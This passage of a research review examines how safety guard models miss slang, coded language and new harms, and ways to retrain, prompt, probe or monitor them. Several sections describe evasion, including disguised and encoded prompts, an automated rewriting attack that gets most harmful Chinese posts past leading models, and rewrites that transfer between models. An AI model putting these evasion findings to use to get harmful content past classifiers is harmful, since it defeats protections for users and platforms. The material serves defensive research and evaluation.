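| Guard | Training prompts | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, unchanged | none | 56.4% | 2.6% | 67.6% |
| TWGuard (7% unsafe prompts) | 16,267 | 94.0% | 0.2% | 96.5% |
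| Balanced, with rewritten prompts | 2,336 | 96.2% | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Balanced, without rewritten prompts | 1,078 | 97.7% | 1.7% | 95.6% |

Llama Guard 3 missed 58 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones, while TWGuard missed 8 and wrongly flagged 1. Since both kinds of error fell, the training did more than make the guard stricter. The base model could evidently be trained to tell safe Taiwanese prompts from unsafe ones, which counts against the idea that its gaps are permanent.

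The smallest version learned from about 535 unsafe prompts. That is too few to teach much slang, so either the base model had already learned most of it or a model could pass the test without that vocabulary.

### What the training may have taught

TWGuard might do well without learning much slang. About 69% of Llama Guard 3's misses were rhetorical questions typical of the Gossiping board, where users phrase insults and provocations as casual enquiries. TWGuard may have learned that such questions are often hostile. The 69% is hard to interpret, though, because Chu and colleagues don't report how common the format was among the prompts that Llama Guard 3 judged correctly.

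The forum also supplied 93% of the unsafe prompts written by people. If most of the safe prompts came from the chatbot, a model could score well partly by recognising forum posts. The team added the rewritten chatbot questions partly because they saw a risk in relying on one source. But if they split the pool at random, about half of the harmful test prompts were also rewrites, and some would have been variants of questions in the training set.

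Selecting prompts with moderation services may also have removed the hardest slang. If neither service recognised the slang in a harmful prompt, that prompt might never have reached an annotator. It might even be in the data as a safe example, because the safe examples came from prompts that scored low for toxicity.

One prompt that Llama Guard 3 missed asks how many years it will take gay people to die out now that they can marry. The words are standard Mandarin, and the hostility is implied. Another uses a crude Hokkien term to ask how to have sex with a girl. Missing vocabulary could explain that miss, but the team didn't test the same question in plain Mandarin, which Llama Guard 3 might also have missed.

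TWGuard also improved on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts in English. Its F1 was 64.5%, compared with a published 53.8% for Llama Guard 3. Taiwanese slang can't explain an improvement in English, so the guard more likely learned a general rule about what to block, especially since Chu and colleagues modelled their labelling on ToxicChat's.

TWGuard also outscored Qwen3Guard and Nemotron Safety Guard v3, which were trained on roughly 107,000 and 37,000 Mandarin prompts. This fits the prediction that general safety data doesn't close a local gap, but TWGuard was also the only one of the three trained on the Taiwanese annotators' judgments of what is unsafe. Qwen3Guard's errors suggest that this difference matters a lot. In strict mode it wrongly flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them political, including a request to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in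 Ukraine. Its main problem was over-flagging political talk, whereas Llama Guard 3 mostly missed slang, indirect sexual language and implicit hate.

The experiment can't show whether fine-tuning helps with slang coined after the base model's training cutoff, because the forum collection dates from 2019 and the chatbot collection from 2023, and Llama 3.1's stated cutoff is December 2023. The team also didn't test TWGuard on terms newer than its own training data.

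Other attempts have closed less of the gap. The small classifier in *AfriGuard* (2026) still did better in English after fine-tuning on English and African-language safety data. Extra training on extremist forum posts improved de Kock and colleagues' small model by only a few points. Neither study used a large guard, so the difference from TWGuard's results may come from the models as much as from the languages.

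### Correct verdicts with wrong interpretations

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* that a model can learn to flag disguised language without learning to understand it. They tested GPT-4o mini on toxic Chinese sentences disguised in three ways. Before fine-tuning, it caught 51–73% of them, depending on the disguise. After fine-tuning on ten examples, it caught 95–99%, but the share of harmless sentences it flagged rose from 2.7% to 30.6%. Fine-tuning on 40 examples didn't reduce the false alarms.

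When Yang and colleagues put ten examples in the prompt instead, the model caught 87–92% and wrongly flagged 4.0%. This approach caused far fewer false alarms, but it makes every input longer.

Neither fine-tuning nor examples in the prompt taught the model to interpret the disguises reliably. Of the disguised texts that the researchers checked, it misread 43–74% after fine-tuning and 30–73% with examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned that odd-looking text is usually toxic. TWGuard avoided a similar rise in false alarms, probably because at least half of each version's training prompts were safe.

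### Reading a guard's activations

A probe can help show whether a guard has understood a message. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. To study slang, researchers could use one as follows:

1. Run harmful and harmless prompts in plain language through the guard and record its activations.
2. Train the probe to tell the two groups apart using only those activations.
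3. Run slang versions of other prompts through the guard and apply the probe without retraining it.
4. Compare the probe's output with the guard's verdict.

If the probe detects harm and the guard outputs "safe", the guard represented the harmful meaning but its output didn't reflect it. More safety training might fix that. If the probe detects nothing, the guard may not have represented the meaning, and it probably needs the missing knowledge. Retraining the probe on slang would invalidate the test, because the probe could learn to recognise the slang itself.

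*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard with disguised English prompts. It found that both guards sometimes represented harmful content and still passed it. For most disguises, however, the probe could not show whether the guard had failed to represent the harm or had represented it and failed to act on it.

Probe results also suggest that general models already contain much of the information a guard needs. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on a frozen Llama 3.1 8B reached F1 scores of 83–99% on three general safety benchmarks. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, in all four model families tested, probes trained on a base model worked about as well on a reasoning model and a chat model derived from it. If this also holds for guards, a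 guard keeps much of its base model's internal representation of harm, which is an assumption behind the inheritance claim.

But a probe may be detecting blunt wording instead of harmful meaning. The probes in the transfer study flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a more direct test on Qwen3Guard. The researchers found the direction in which its activations shift when a request becomes blunter, then pushed the activations for mildly worded harmful requests in that direction without changing the text. The share flagged rose from 26% to as much as 91%, while a random push of the same size had almost no effect. This was one intervention on one guard, but it suggests that a probe may miss a request in slang or coded language because the wording is mild, even if the guard has represented the meaning.

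### Definitions and examples at decision time

An operator can also supply missing knowledge without retraining, by adding a definition to the guard's input. *From Utterances to Networks* (Wang, Underwood and Sun, 2026) tested four small general-purpose models on 1,333 Reddit comments, using glossaries written by each community's moderators. The models had F1 scores of 84–93% when given one term and its definition and asked whether a comment used the term in that sense, but 63–84% when given the whole glossary. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model for Nemotron Safety Guard v3, dropped the most, from 87% to 63%.

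The researchers blame the longer prompts, which often led the models to add commentary instead of following the output format. For their main analysis, they searched each comment for listed terms and supplied only the matching definitions. A guard's operator could do the same. Even with a single definition, about 15% of the uses that Llama marked as slang were not slang. The researchers did not test the models without definitions, so the size of the gain is unknown. The terms were also everyday community slang.

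A glossary can't help with a term that nobody has added to it. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a drug-slang detector on context, using forum sentences that contained any of 46 explicit drug names. One part of the detector learned to predict, with the name hidden, whether the missing word referred to a drug. A second part looked at the word itself to reduce false alarms, and the system combined the two scores. It found 4.23 times as many distinct drug terms as detectors based on word lists. It might do worse on a short request to a chatbot, because its training sentences came from drug forums, where the surrounding words reveal a lot.

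Another option is to describe the general ways people code language, which should go out of date more slowly than a glossary. The 11-part description by Firoozfar and colleagues raised accuracy at spotting coded posts by 5.8 points for GPT-5.4, 3.0 for DeepSeek V4 and 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with a prompt without it. Two of the four older, narrower descriptions they tested made all three models less accurate than no description. With the full description, GPT-5.4 marked more of the coded expressions, but the share of its marked expressions that were actually coded fell from 79% to 71%.

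Retrieval systems select information to give the guard for each message. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes one built at Meta, which uses a classifier fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B. For each prompt, the system finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones in a library, and gives them to the classifier with explanations. Adding 1,691 new examples to the library, without retraining the classifier, raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.23 to 0.79 on a dataset unlike the training data.

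The new examples came from the same sources as the test prompts, which were written for image generators. All the safe prompts in that test were photo captions, so the examples may have helped the classifier recognise captions more than they helped it recognise harm. The score also covers every possible threshold, so it doesn't show how many false positives an operator would face. *Enhancing LLM-based Hatred and Toxicity Detection with Meta-Toxic Knowledge Graph* (2024) does report that retrieved knowledge about toxic language significantly lowered the false positive rate.

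Retrieval's clearer advantage is speed. Chen and colleagues estimate that updating the library takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. Guards can still be retrained often. The production guard in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) went through six new versions to counter threats found between April and June 2026.

Live web search might help guards most with very recent terms, as it did when Kim and colleagues had models define new Korean words. But defining a term is only part of a guard's job, and none of these experiments gave a guard live search results.

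### Naming the harm in the policy

When a guard interprets a message correctly but its policy doesn't cover the harm, the operator can rewrite the policy. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Classification is a RAG problem*, using a product of their employer, Contextual AI. The product looks up relevant passages in a written hate speech policy and gives them to a model derived from Llama 3.3, which decides whether the message breaks the policy.

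One experiment added three groups to the policy's list of protected identities: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of human-like animal characters). The system's F1 was 98.8% on the original groups and 97.2% on 1,380 new test sentences about the added groups. Llama Guard 3's F1, judged only on its hate category, fell from 88.7% to 42.0%.

Willats and colleagues didn't change Llama Guard 3's policy, so the comparison favours their own system. They write that users can't adjust Llama Guard 3's protected groups without retraining, although Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard to take its categories from the prompt. The results still show how large a gap can be when vocabulary isn't the problem, since Llama Guard 3 can surely interpret the word "homeless".

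The system wrongly flagged 9.1% of the harmless sentences about the new groups, compared with 3.7% for the original groups. Removing furries from the policy also reduced the share of hateful sentences about Trump voters that the system caught, from 94% to 86%. An operator who edits a policy therefore needs to retest the parts that stayed the same. Looking up passages also adds time and computation, though the team gives no figures.

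Some guards can apply a new policy without a retrieval system. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral among the guards trained to follow whatever policy is in the prompt. In the Taiwanese test, gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest false positive rate of any guard, at 7.0%. But Chu and colleagues had given it Llama Guard's general policy, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do with a policy that defines Taiwanese terms. A simple test of this repair would be to add a new drug's street name and meaning to the guard's policy, then measure misses and false positives.

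### Reasoning before the verdict

A guard that writes out its reasoning may be able to work through an unfamiliar phrase before giving a verdict. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) measured the effect of reasoning by training several guards at NVIDIA from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all on WildGuard's training data. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote the reasoning that the guards learned to imitate. The table gives average F1 on standard safety tests and on tests with policies that the guards hadn't seen in training.

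| Version | Standard tests | New policies | Extra time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 83.2% | 84.5% | none |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1% | 85.4% | 35% |
| Full reasoning | 84.1% | 87.8% | 171% |
| Trained both ways, reasoning switched off | 84.7% | 85.5% | none |

Full reasoning raised F1 by less than a point on the standard tests and by about three points on new policies, while nearly tripling the time per item. An operator might reasonably keep it off until a policy changes. All the tests were in English, and none focused on slang. F1 doesn't show whether the gains came from fewer misses or fewer false alarms.

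The version without reasoning also tests how much the base model matters. It averaged 83.2% on the standard tests, the same as WildGuard, which was trained on the same data but has a Mistral base. This agrees with Rao and colleagues' conclusion that training data matters more than the base, at least for messages in ordinary language.

A model can't reason its way to a term's meaning if it hasn't learned that meaning and the message gives no clues to it. The models Carpenter and colleagues tested reasoned before answering but still missed many of the opioid tweets with unfamiliar names. When GPT-4 was told to reconsider its answers, it became less accurate on the tweets used to develop the prompt. Mei and colleagues got much better results with a four-step procedure for inferring the meaning of slang from context. A guard may need training in that kind of inference, because training it to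 reason about harm in general doesn't necessarily teach it to interpret slang.

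## Observation of new harms after deployment

Someone has to notice what a guard model misses before an operator can fine-tune it, give it definitions or rewrite its policy. With new harms, this may happen long after release. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes a review of lessons made with Aila, a lesson-planning assistant for teachers, by the team behind it. The difficult cases included lessons on events more recent than the underlying model's training data, such as the 2024 American election.

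### New names, new instances and new categories

Some new terms are only new names for old harms, as "unalive" was for suicide. The guard's policy already covers these harms, and the guard can often infer a term's meaning from the rest of the message. This is harder when the message contains several coded words.

A new synthetic drug or extremist network is a new instance of a harm that the policy covers. A guard can generalise to it if the message shows what kind of thing the name refers to. Someone who asks how to get an unfamiliar powder through customs unnoticed is probably smuggling, whatever the powder is called. But a request for a friendly message welcoming new members to a group sounds harmless unless the guard has learned what the group does.

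Occasionally a whole category of harm is new. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, give the example of an AI agent that deletes someone's emails without permission. Even a guard that interprets every word of the exchange correctly could miss this harm, because the usual definitions of harmful content or cybercrime may not cover it.

### A new opioid and a new extremist network

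Isotonitazene is one of the nitazenes, a family of very strong synthetic opioids. The EU's drugs agency first received reports of it in 2019, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issued an emergency ban in August 2020. That ban came more than three years before the stated training cutoff of Llama 3.1 (December 2023), the base of Llama Guard 3 and Nemotron Safety Guard v3. In July 2024 the DEA banned a close relative, N-desethyl isotonitazene, seven months after Llama 3.1's cutoff and only a month before Llama Guard 4's.

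The newer drug's chemical name contains the older drug's name, so a guard that had learned "isotonitazene" could probably infer what the newer name refers to.

764 is an online network whose members groom and blackmail children into harming themselves or producing sexual images. It began in about 2021. The FBI named it in a public warning in September 2023, and in March 2025 warned of a sharp increase in its activity. Llama 3.1's stated cutoff falls three months after the first warning. But Pęzik and colleagues measured the 8B model's knowledge of news and found that it drops off in March 2023, six months before that warning. Guards built on the 8B model may have learned almost nothing about the network, and its name is an ordinary number that gives no hint of danger.

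This comparison of dates shows which guards had a chance to learn the names, but not whether they did or whether they would flag a request that used them. It leaves out Qwen3Guard because Alibaba publishes no cutoff for its base model.

### Abuse classifiers tested on later posts

Researchers have measured more directly how well older abuse classifiers work on later text. They usually train two versions of a classifier from the same collection of posts, one on a random sample and tested on the rest, the other on the earliest posts and tested on the latest. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of German news comments, points out that the random method assumes language does not change, which tends to make classifiers look better than they are. *HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found sharp drops in performance on posts far from the training period.

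However, the drops vary a lot. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on five collections. In this table, F1 averages the scores for abusive and harmless posts, while recall covers only abusive posts.

| Collection | Period covered | F1, random / later posts | Recall, random / later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 87.6% / 74.7% | 84.0% / 40.2% |
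| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9% / 65.1% | 50.4% / 31.4% |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4% / 72.7% | 55.0% / 42.4% |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 92.1% / 91.4% | 83.8% / 77.4% |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5% / 76.8% | 64.2% / 74.8% |

On the first English collection, the classifier missed 16% of abusive posts with the random method and 60% of the later abusive posts. Jin and colleagues concluded that changes of topic caused most of the decline. New slang contributed little. Many of the later posts attacked contestants on an Australian cooking show, and the classifier hadn't learned to associate their names with abuse. It did better when a post also contained a word like "girls".

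Their check only partly supports this. When they removed topic-specific words from the posts, the gap in F1 shrank from 12.9 points to 9.7, but this was because the random-method score fell by almost six points while the score on later posts fell by nearly three. The Chinese result is better evidence that topics matter. That collection came from searches for general terms such as "feminism" instead of current events, and performance barely changed over eight years.

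The base model's training cutoff can't explain the English decline, because the classifier was built on RoBERTa, which dates from 2019, and the newest post in the collection is from January 2016. RoBERTa's pretraining data could have covered the cooking show, but the labelled examples predate it. If a guard does worse on recent messages, its fine-tuning data may be out of date even if its base model is not.

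*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) separated new vocabulary from other changes. The researchers first tested 20 language models and moderation services on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 76% to 60%, even though all the posts predated its training cutoff. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on a word's older associations, such as the association of "gammon" with ham after it became a political insult.

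The falling F1 is misleading, though, because hateful posts also became rarer in the sample. One small model labelled essentially every post harmless, and its scores imply that about half of the posts were hateful in 2017 but only about 29% in 2022. If so, GPT-4o caught roughly 80% of the hateful posts in both years, and Google's Perspective API caught about a third in both. At least one model, FLAN-T5-xl, did get worse, catching about 73% of hateful posts in 2017 and 66% in 2022.

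To test the effect of vocabulary alone, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 NEO-BENCH sentences with a new word of the same meaning, so the right verdict stayed the same. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of the sentences, GPT-3.5 on 14.9% and Perspective on 2.9%. The researchers found no evidence that earlier exposure to the words had affected the results. They did not test familiar synonyms for comparison, so some of the changes may reflect sensitivity to any rewording.

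### A guard updated in production

The most detailed record of a deployed guard comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. It deployed a guard built on Qwen3 1.7B on 30 March 2026 and monitored customer traffic until June. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* follows six threats that got past the guard. Three were ways of disguising familiar requests. The other three were harms the guard's training had not covered: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and help with gambling.

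Gambling and territorial disputes are both older than Qwen3, so these cases show how a guard handles a category it wasn't trained on rather than a harm that was new to its base model.

Sangfor mostly learned of such gaps from customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through. It also had an automatic check for unfamiliar subjects. An embedding model compares each conversation x with the ten most similar training examples:

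s(x) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(x, xᵢ))

Here cos is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings, so a high s means the conversation is unlike anything in the training data. The system groups high-scoring conversations and sends a group to human reviewers once it has at least 30 members, so a rare but serious harm might never produce a large enough group.

Once reviewers confirm a gap, the repair is largely automatic:

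1. Language models write about 4,000 training examples. The harmless half covers the same subject as the harmful half, so the guard can't succeed just by recognising the topic.
2. The system keeps every example that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easier ones.
3. It trains a new guard from the original Qwen3 base on everything kept so far.
4. It releases the new guard if F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. Otherwise it trains the guard further or generates new data.

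The table gives F1 for the three uncovered harms.

| Harm | Original guard | Just before its update | Just after | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Gambling help | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

On gambling, the original guard caught 42.6% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. The updated version caught 98.9% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. Each of these three updates took about 16 hours, including two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did everything by hand. That count starts when staff begin to confirm the problem, so it leaves out the time the harm had been getting through unnoticed, which may be the longer delay for a new harm.

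The guard lost very little performance on older categories, and no later update lowered F1 on any of the three harms by as much as a point. Over all six updates, scores rose on five general safety benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the sixth, OpenAI's moderation set, although the gambling update temporarily lowered that score by four points. The losses were probably small because the guard was retrained from the base model on all the accumulated examples.

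These results are biased in the system's favor in some ways. Sangfor chose the six threats from 15 that arose in the period, and built their test sets mainly from its own traffic. Updates also had to score above 95% to be released, so the table could not have listed a failed repair as an update. The system resolved 14 of the 15 cases, but it failed twice to fix an attack in a language with little training data before staff took over. It probably failed because the models writing the examples were weak in that language, which is worrying because they could be just as weak in new slang.

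Other guards also did badly on territorial misinformation. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.9%, ShieldGemma 9B 0.1% and Qwen3Guard 8B 21.2%. They have different base models, but their policies also differ from Sangfor's, which reflects Chinese content rules. Llama Guard 3 has no category for claims about borders, so letting them through was mostly correct under its own policy.

AdaptiveGuard, a competing system, retrains itself when messages look unusual. Neither kind of misinformation triggered retraining, because the messages looked ordinary. Both a guard and the alarm meant to warn its operator may therefore miss a new harm described in everyday language.

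### How researchers find emerging terms

Developers can search for new terms directly instead of waiting for customers to complain. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) introduces the FETCH! test for this task. A system receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dogwhistles that occur in it, and has to find the others. Scores use F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because people have to check the suggestions.

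The researchers' own method, EarShot, looks for the posts closest in meaning to ones containing known dogwhistles. Then either a language model lists possible dogwhistles in those posts, or a classifier filters the posts and other software extracts keywords. EarShot scored 23.3% on Reddit posts that all contained a dogwhistle, 5.7% on posts from Gab, a far-right network, and 4.6% on seven million tweets. The best earlier methods scored 5.9%, 1.9% and 2.5% respectively.

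On the tweets, Llama 3.1 8B found 60% of the remaining dogwhistles but scored low because fewer than 1% of its suggestions were right. A reviewer would have to read more than a hundred suggestions to find each real one. Filtering with a hate speech classifier produced fewer false leads, but on Gab it mostly turned up open slurs, probably because the classifier removed posts it didn't label as hateful.

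Newer terms were harder to find, including one coined in 2020, well before Llama 3.1's cutoff. That fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models learn words slowly. The language models' training data may also have included the published glossary from which Sasse and colleagues took their answers, in which case even these low scores would overstate the models' ability to find new terms.

In *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media*, Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) got better results by narrowing their search. They collected extremist platform posts that contained known antisemitic expressions and picked out frequent two- or three-word phrases. They dropped phrases that were already on their list of known expressions or openly mentioned Jews. They then used a version of BERT, further trained on similar posts, to compare the context of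 each remaining phrase with the contexts of the known expressions.

This left 94 candidates, of which 29 were antisemitic. The system identified 83% of those 29 and was right about 63% of the phrases it labelled antisemitic. A person could check a list that short in an afternoon, and the researchers intended people to do so before any platform used the terms.

Many of the terms that Kikkisetti and colleagues called "emerging" were new only to their software. They counted a phrase as antisemitic if it appeared in existing glossaries or if the first page of a web search connected it with antisemitism, so a code that nobody had written about yet would have counted as a mistake. The method also ignored single words. It may work well for spotting terms that are spreading beyond their original community, but its scores are little evidence of how well it detects terms in their first weeks of use.

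### A specialist for each new threat

Once an operator knows about a new threat, it has to update the guard to detect that threat without weakening its existing detection. Mo and colleagues propose adding a small specialist instead of retraining the whole guard. In their system, RouteGuard, a router reads each conversation and sends it to one or more of five specialists, or to none if it looks safe. The specialists cover AI agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. For a new threat, the developer trains one more specialist, leaves the others unchanged, and updates the router with a 20% sample of data from every area.

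To test this, Mo and colleagues introduced the five areas one at a time, as if each had just emerged. Single guards fine-tuned on each area in turn got worse at naming the type of harm, while RouteGuard kept more of its earlier ability. All five areas already existed and had plenty of labelled data, so the experiment tests whether guards forget what they learned more than how they handle new harms.

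The design makes less difference when all the data is available from the start. RouteGuard 8B reached an F1 of 91.5% on unsafe conversations, and an ordinary fine-tuned Qwen3Guard 8B reached 91.3%. On two sources kept out of training, RouteGuard scored well above Qwen3Guard (66.3% against 36.9%) but about the same as a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 (66.1%). Specialists helped most with AI agents, where a 0.6B specialist beat a single guard of the same size by nearly 14 points at naming the type of violation. On social risks, the gain was under two points.

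Each specialist also starts from Qwen3Guard 0.6B, so any new words it recognizes come from that model or from its own training examples. The router has the same limitation. If it classifies a message in unfamiliar slang as harmless conversation, the message won't reach any specialist.

Sangfor fully retrained its guard in about six hours on eight GPUs with almost no forgetting, which suggests that a small guard may not need specialists. The case for specialists is probably stronger for large guards, or for operators who have not kept their old training data. Mo and colleagues compared their system with guards fine-tuned on one area after another, not with one retrained on everything each time a threat appeared, so their expansion test doesn't show whether specialists work better than full retraining.

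### Benchmarks that follow events

Most safety benchmarks can't show how a guard handles new harms because their questions stay the same. Naphade (2026) notes in *AIR-BENCH Live* that several well-known benchmarks, including WildGuard's, have lists of harms that were fixed at release. Some have had later versions, but none is continuously updated to cover new regulation or to add new prompts as models improve.

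*LiveSecBench* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese benchmark that changes over time. Its team starts from public incidents and user reports, uses software to generate variations, and has people check the results. The team drops questions that most models now handle safely. The December 2025 edition had 852 questions and ranked 57 models. *SafetyQuizzer* (Shi, Jing and colleagues, 2025) makes greater use of current events, with a system that retrieves recent news and writes it into test questions.

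Both projects test whether general models answer safely, not whether guards flag the questions. LiveSecBench's rankings come from head-to-head comparisons of answers, so they don't provide a miss rate. They also don't separate incidents from before and after each model's cutoff. Without that split, a low score could mean that a model doesn't know about an event or that it answers dangerous questions too readily.

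Such a benchmark needs continuing work to stay current. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that the safety benchmark from SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing group, had gone about a year and a half without an update, while the group posted news of its other benchmarks every week. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, was still publishing new safety results every quarter.

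## Measurements of whether guards miss the same items

An operator who can't update a guard model quickly may add a second guard and block anything that either one flags. This helps only when the second guard catches a harmful item that the first misses. A harmful item that both guards label safe, called a joint miss, still gets through.

### From miss rates to joint misses

Suppose two guards each miss 40% of the same harmful items. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the items. If they missed exactly the same items, the joint miss rate would be 40%, and if their misses never coincided it would be zero. For miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate J always lies within these limits:

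max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

To place J within that range, someone has to compare the two guards' verdicts item by item. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that relates J to the correlation ρ between two models' errors:

J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both guards in the example miss the same 30% of the items, then ρ = (0.30 − 0.16) / 0.24, or about 0.58. The second guard then catches only a quarter of what the first one misses, compared with 60% if their errors were independent.

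### Why hard items create overlap

Two guards can have correlated errors without sharing a base model or any training data, because some items are hard for almost every guard. For example, *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards against several kinds of attack, and encoded prompts lowered scores the most.

Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard. Each guard misses 10% of the easy items and 70% of the hard ones, and within each half their errors are independent. Each guard still misses 40% overall, as before. Both guards miss 1% of the easy items and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall, which gives a correlation of about 0.38. Differences in difficulty alone therefore produce a correlation more than half as large as the one in the first example.

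A high correlation between the misses of two guards with the same base model is therefore weak evidence that they inherited their gaps from it. Stronger evidence would come from comparing them with guards that have different bases but similar individual miss rates on the same test items. If two same-base guards both miss the same 30% of items, and two different-base guards both miss the same 25%, the shared base might explain the extra five points, but so might shared fine-tuning data.

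Even this comparison would miss gaps that all base models share. If no base model has learned a drug's new street name, guards will tend to miss it whichever base model they use, and the item will just look hard. Such gaps may be common, given how often three companies' models failed on the same Chinese expressions. Equal overlap in the two groups would be evidence against gaps specific to one model family, but it would not rule out gaps shared by all base models.

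The guards must also read exactly the same text. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, note that many attack tests break this rule because the attacker rewrites a request separately for each safeguard. Such a test shows whether each of two safeguards can be beaten by some version of the request, but not whether the same version beats both. They tested seven safeguards around a language model, and no pair's failures clearly overlapped more than those of two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. The difficulty of the requests explained much of the overlap.

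### What published guard scores imply

No published study appears to have compared guards that share a base model with guards that don't, item by item, on slang. Guard developers usually publish only miss rates or F1 scores. These scores still put some limits on how many misses the guards could share, if the guards were tested on the same items.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports scores from a single benchmark run for 15 guards, including Llama Guard 3 and Nemotron Safety Guard v3, which both descend from Llama 3.1 8B. On one test set, Llama Guard 3 missed 66% of the harmful items and Nemotron missed 42%, so Nemotron caught at least 24% of the items that were harmful while Llama Guard 3 missed them. On another set, the miss rates were 43% and 26%, which puts that share at 17% or more. Evidently, a guard can miss many items that another guard with the same base model catches. However, the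 paper is about prompt injection, jailbreaks and obfuscated attacks, so unfamiliar words may have caused few of these misses.

On a third set, the two guards missed 38% and 39%, so their joint miss rate could be anything from zero to 38%.

A large number of joint misses may also mean very little. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Llama Guard 3 passed 321 of 344 harmful requests and Qwen3Guard passed 245. Both must have passed at least 222 of them, which sounds like a serious shared weakness. But independent errors would produce about 229, because a guard that passes nearly everything will share most of any other guard's misses. WildGuard passed 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 153, so those two could have anywhere from zero to 153 requests in common. (Each request came in several wordings, and the counts appear to be by request, so two guards may have passed different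 wordings of the same one.)

For slang, the totals from RabakBench imply that Llama Guard 3 (built on Llama) and DuoGuard (built on Qwen) missed the same harmful Singlish items in at least 16% of cases. So guards from different families share misses on local speech, but the cause could be their policies as much as their vocabulary.

### Rewriting the same items for different models

In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how well a disguise that defeats one model works on another. They collected 5,002 Chinese items that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms and were later reported by users. The items cover advertising that lures users elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Experts annotated each item's real meaning, and software grouped the items into 229 clusters with similar content and disguises.

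The test then imitates people who keep revising a blocked post:

1. A language model rewrites every item in a cluster using one shared strategy.
2. The model under test decides whether to block each rewrite.
3. Another language model call checks whether a reader could still recognise the harmful intent.
4. The system studies the failures and proposes a new strategy, which it keeps only if the cluster's score improves.

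Seven leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed an average of 38.4% of the original items. After twelve rounds, 80.3% of the rewrites got past them and remained readable. The success rate depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. Against Gemini, it fell from 73.0% to 39.9% when Qwen3-32B replaced DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The test includes no harmless posts, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

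Jian and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 real moderation samples, half of them harmful. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, but rose slightly for Qwen3-8B (91.2% to 91.4%) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (90.6% to 92.5%). These results aren't directly comparable with TWGuard's much better one, because the attack adapted to each fine-tuned model separately and could work around whatever the model had learned. Fine-tuning might have helped considerably on a fixed set of items.

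In one cluster, about luring users to other social media accounts, the seven models missed none of the original items but an average of 94.2% after rewriting. All seven were vulnerable on this subject, but each was tested on its own set of rewrites, so the results show little about whether the models miss the same items.

Jian and colleagues' transfer test comes closer to measuring joint misses. For each of three models, they took 1,000 of the final rewrites aimed at that model and gave them unchanged to the other two. The first two columns of figures in this table are published success rates, and the last two are calculated from them.

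| Rewrites aimed at | Also given to | Success on first model | Success on second model | Success on both if independent | Possible range for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 50.3% | 38.5% | 26.9–50.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 32.0–55.4% |
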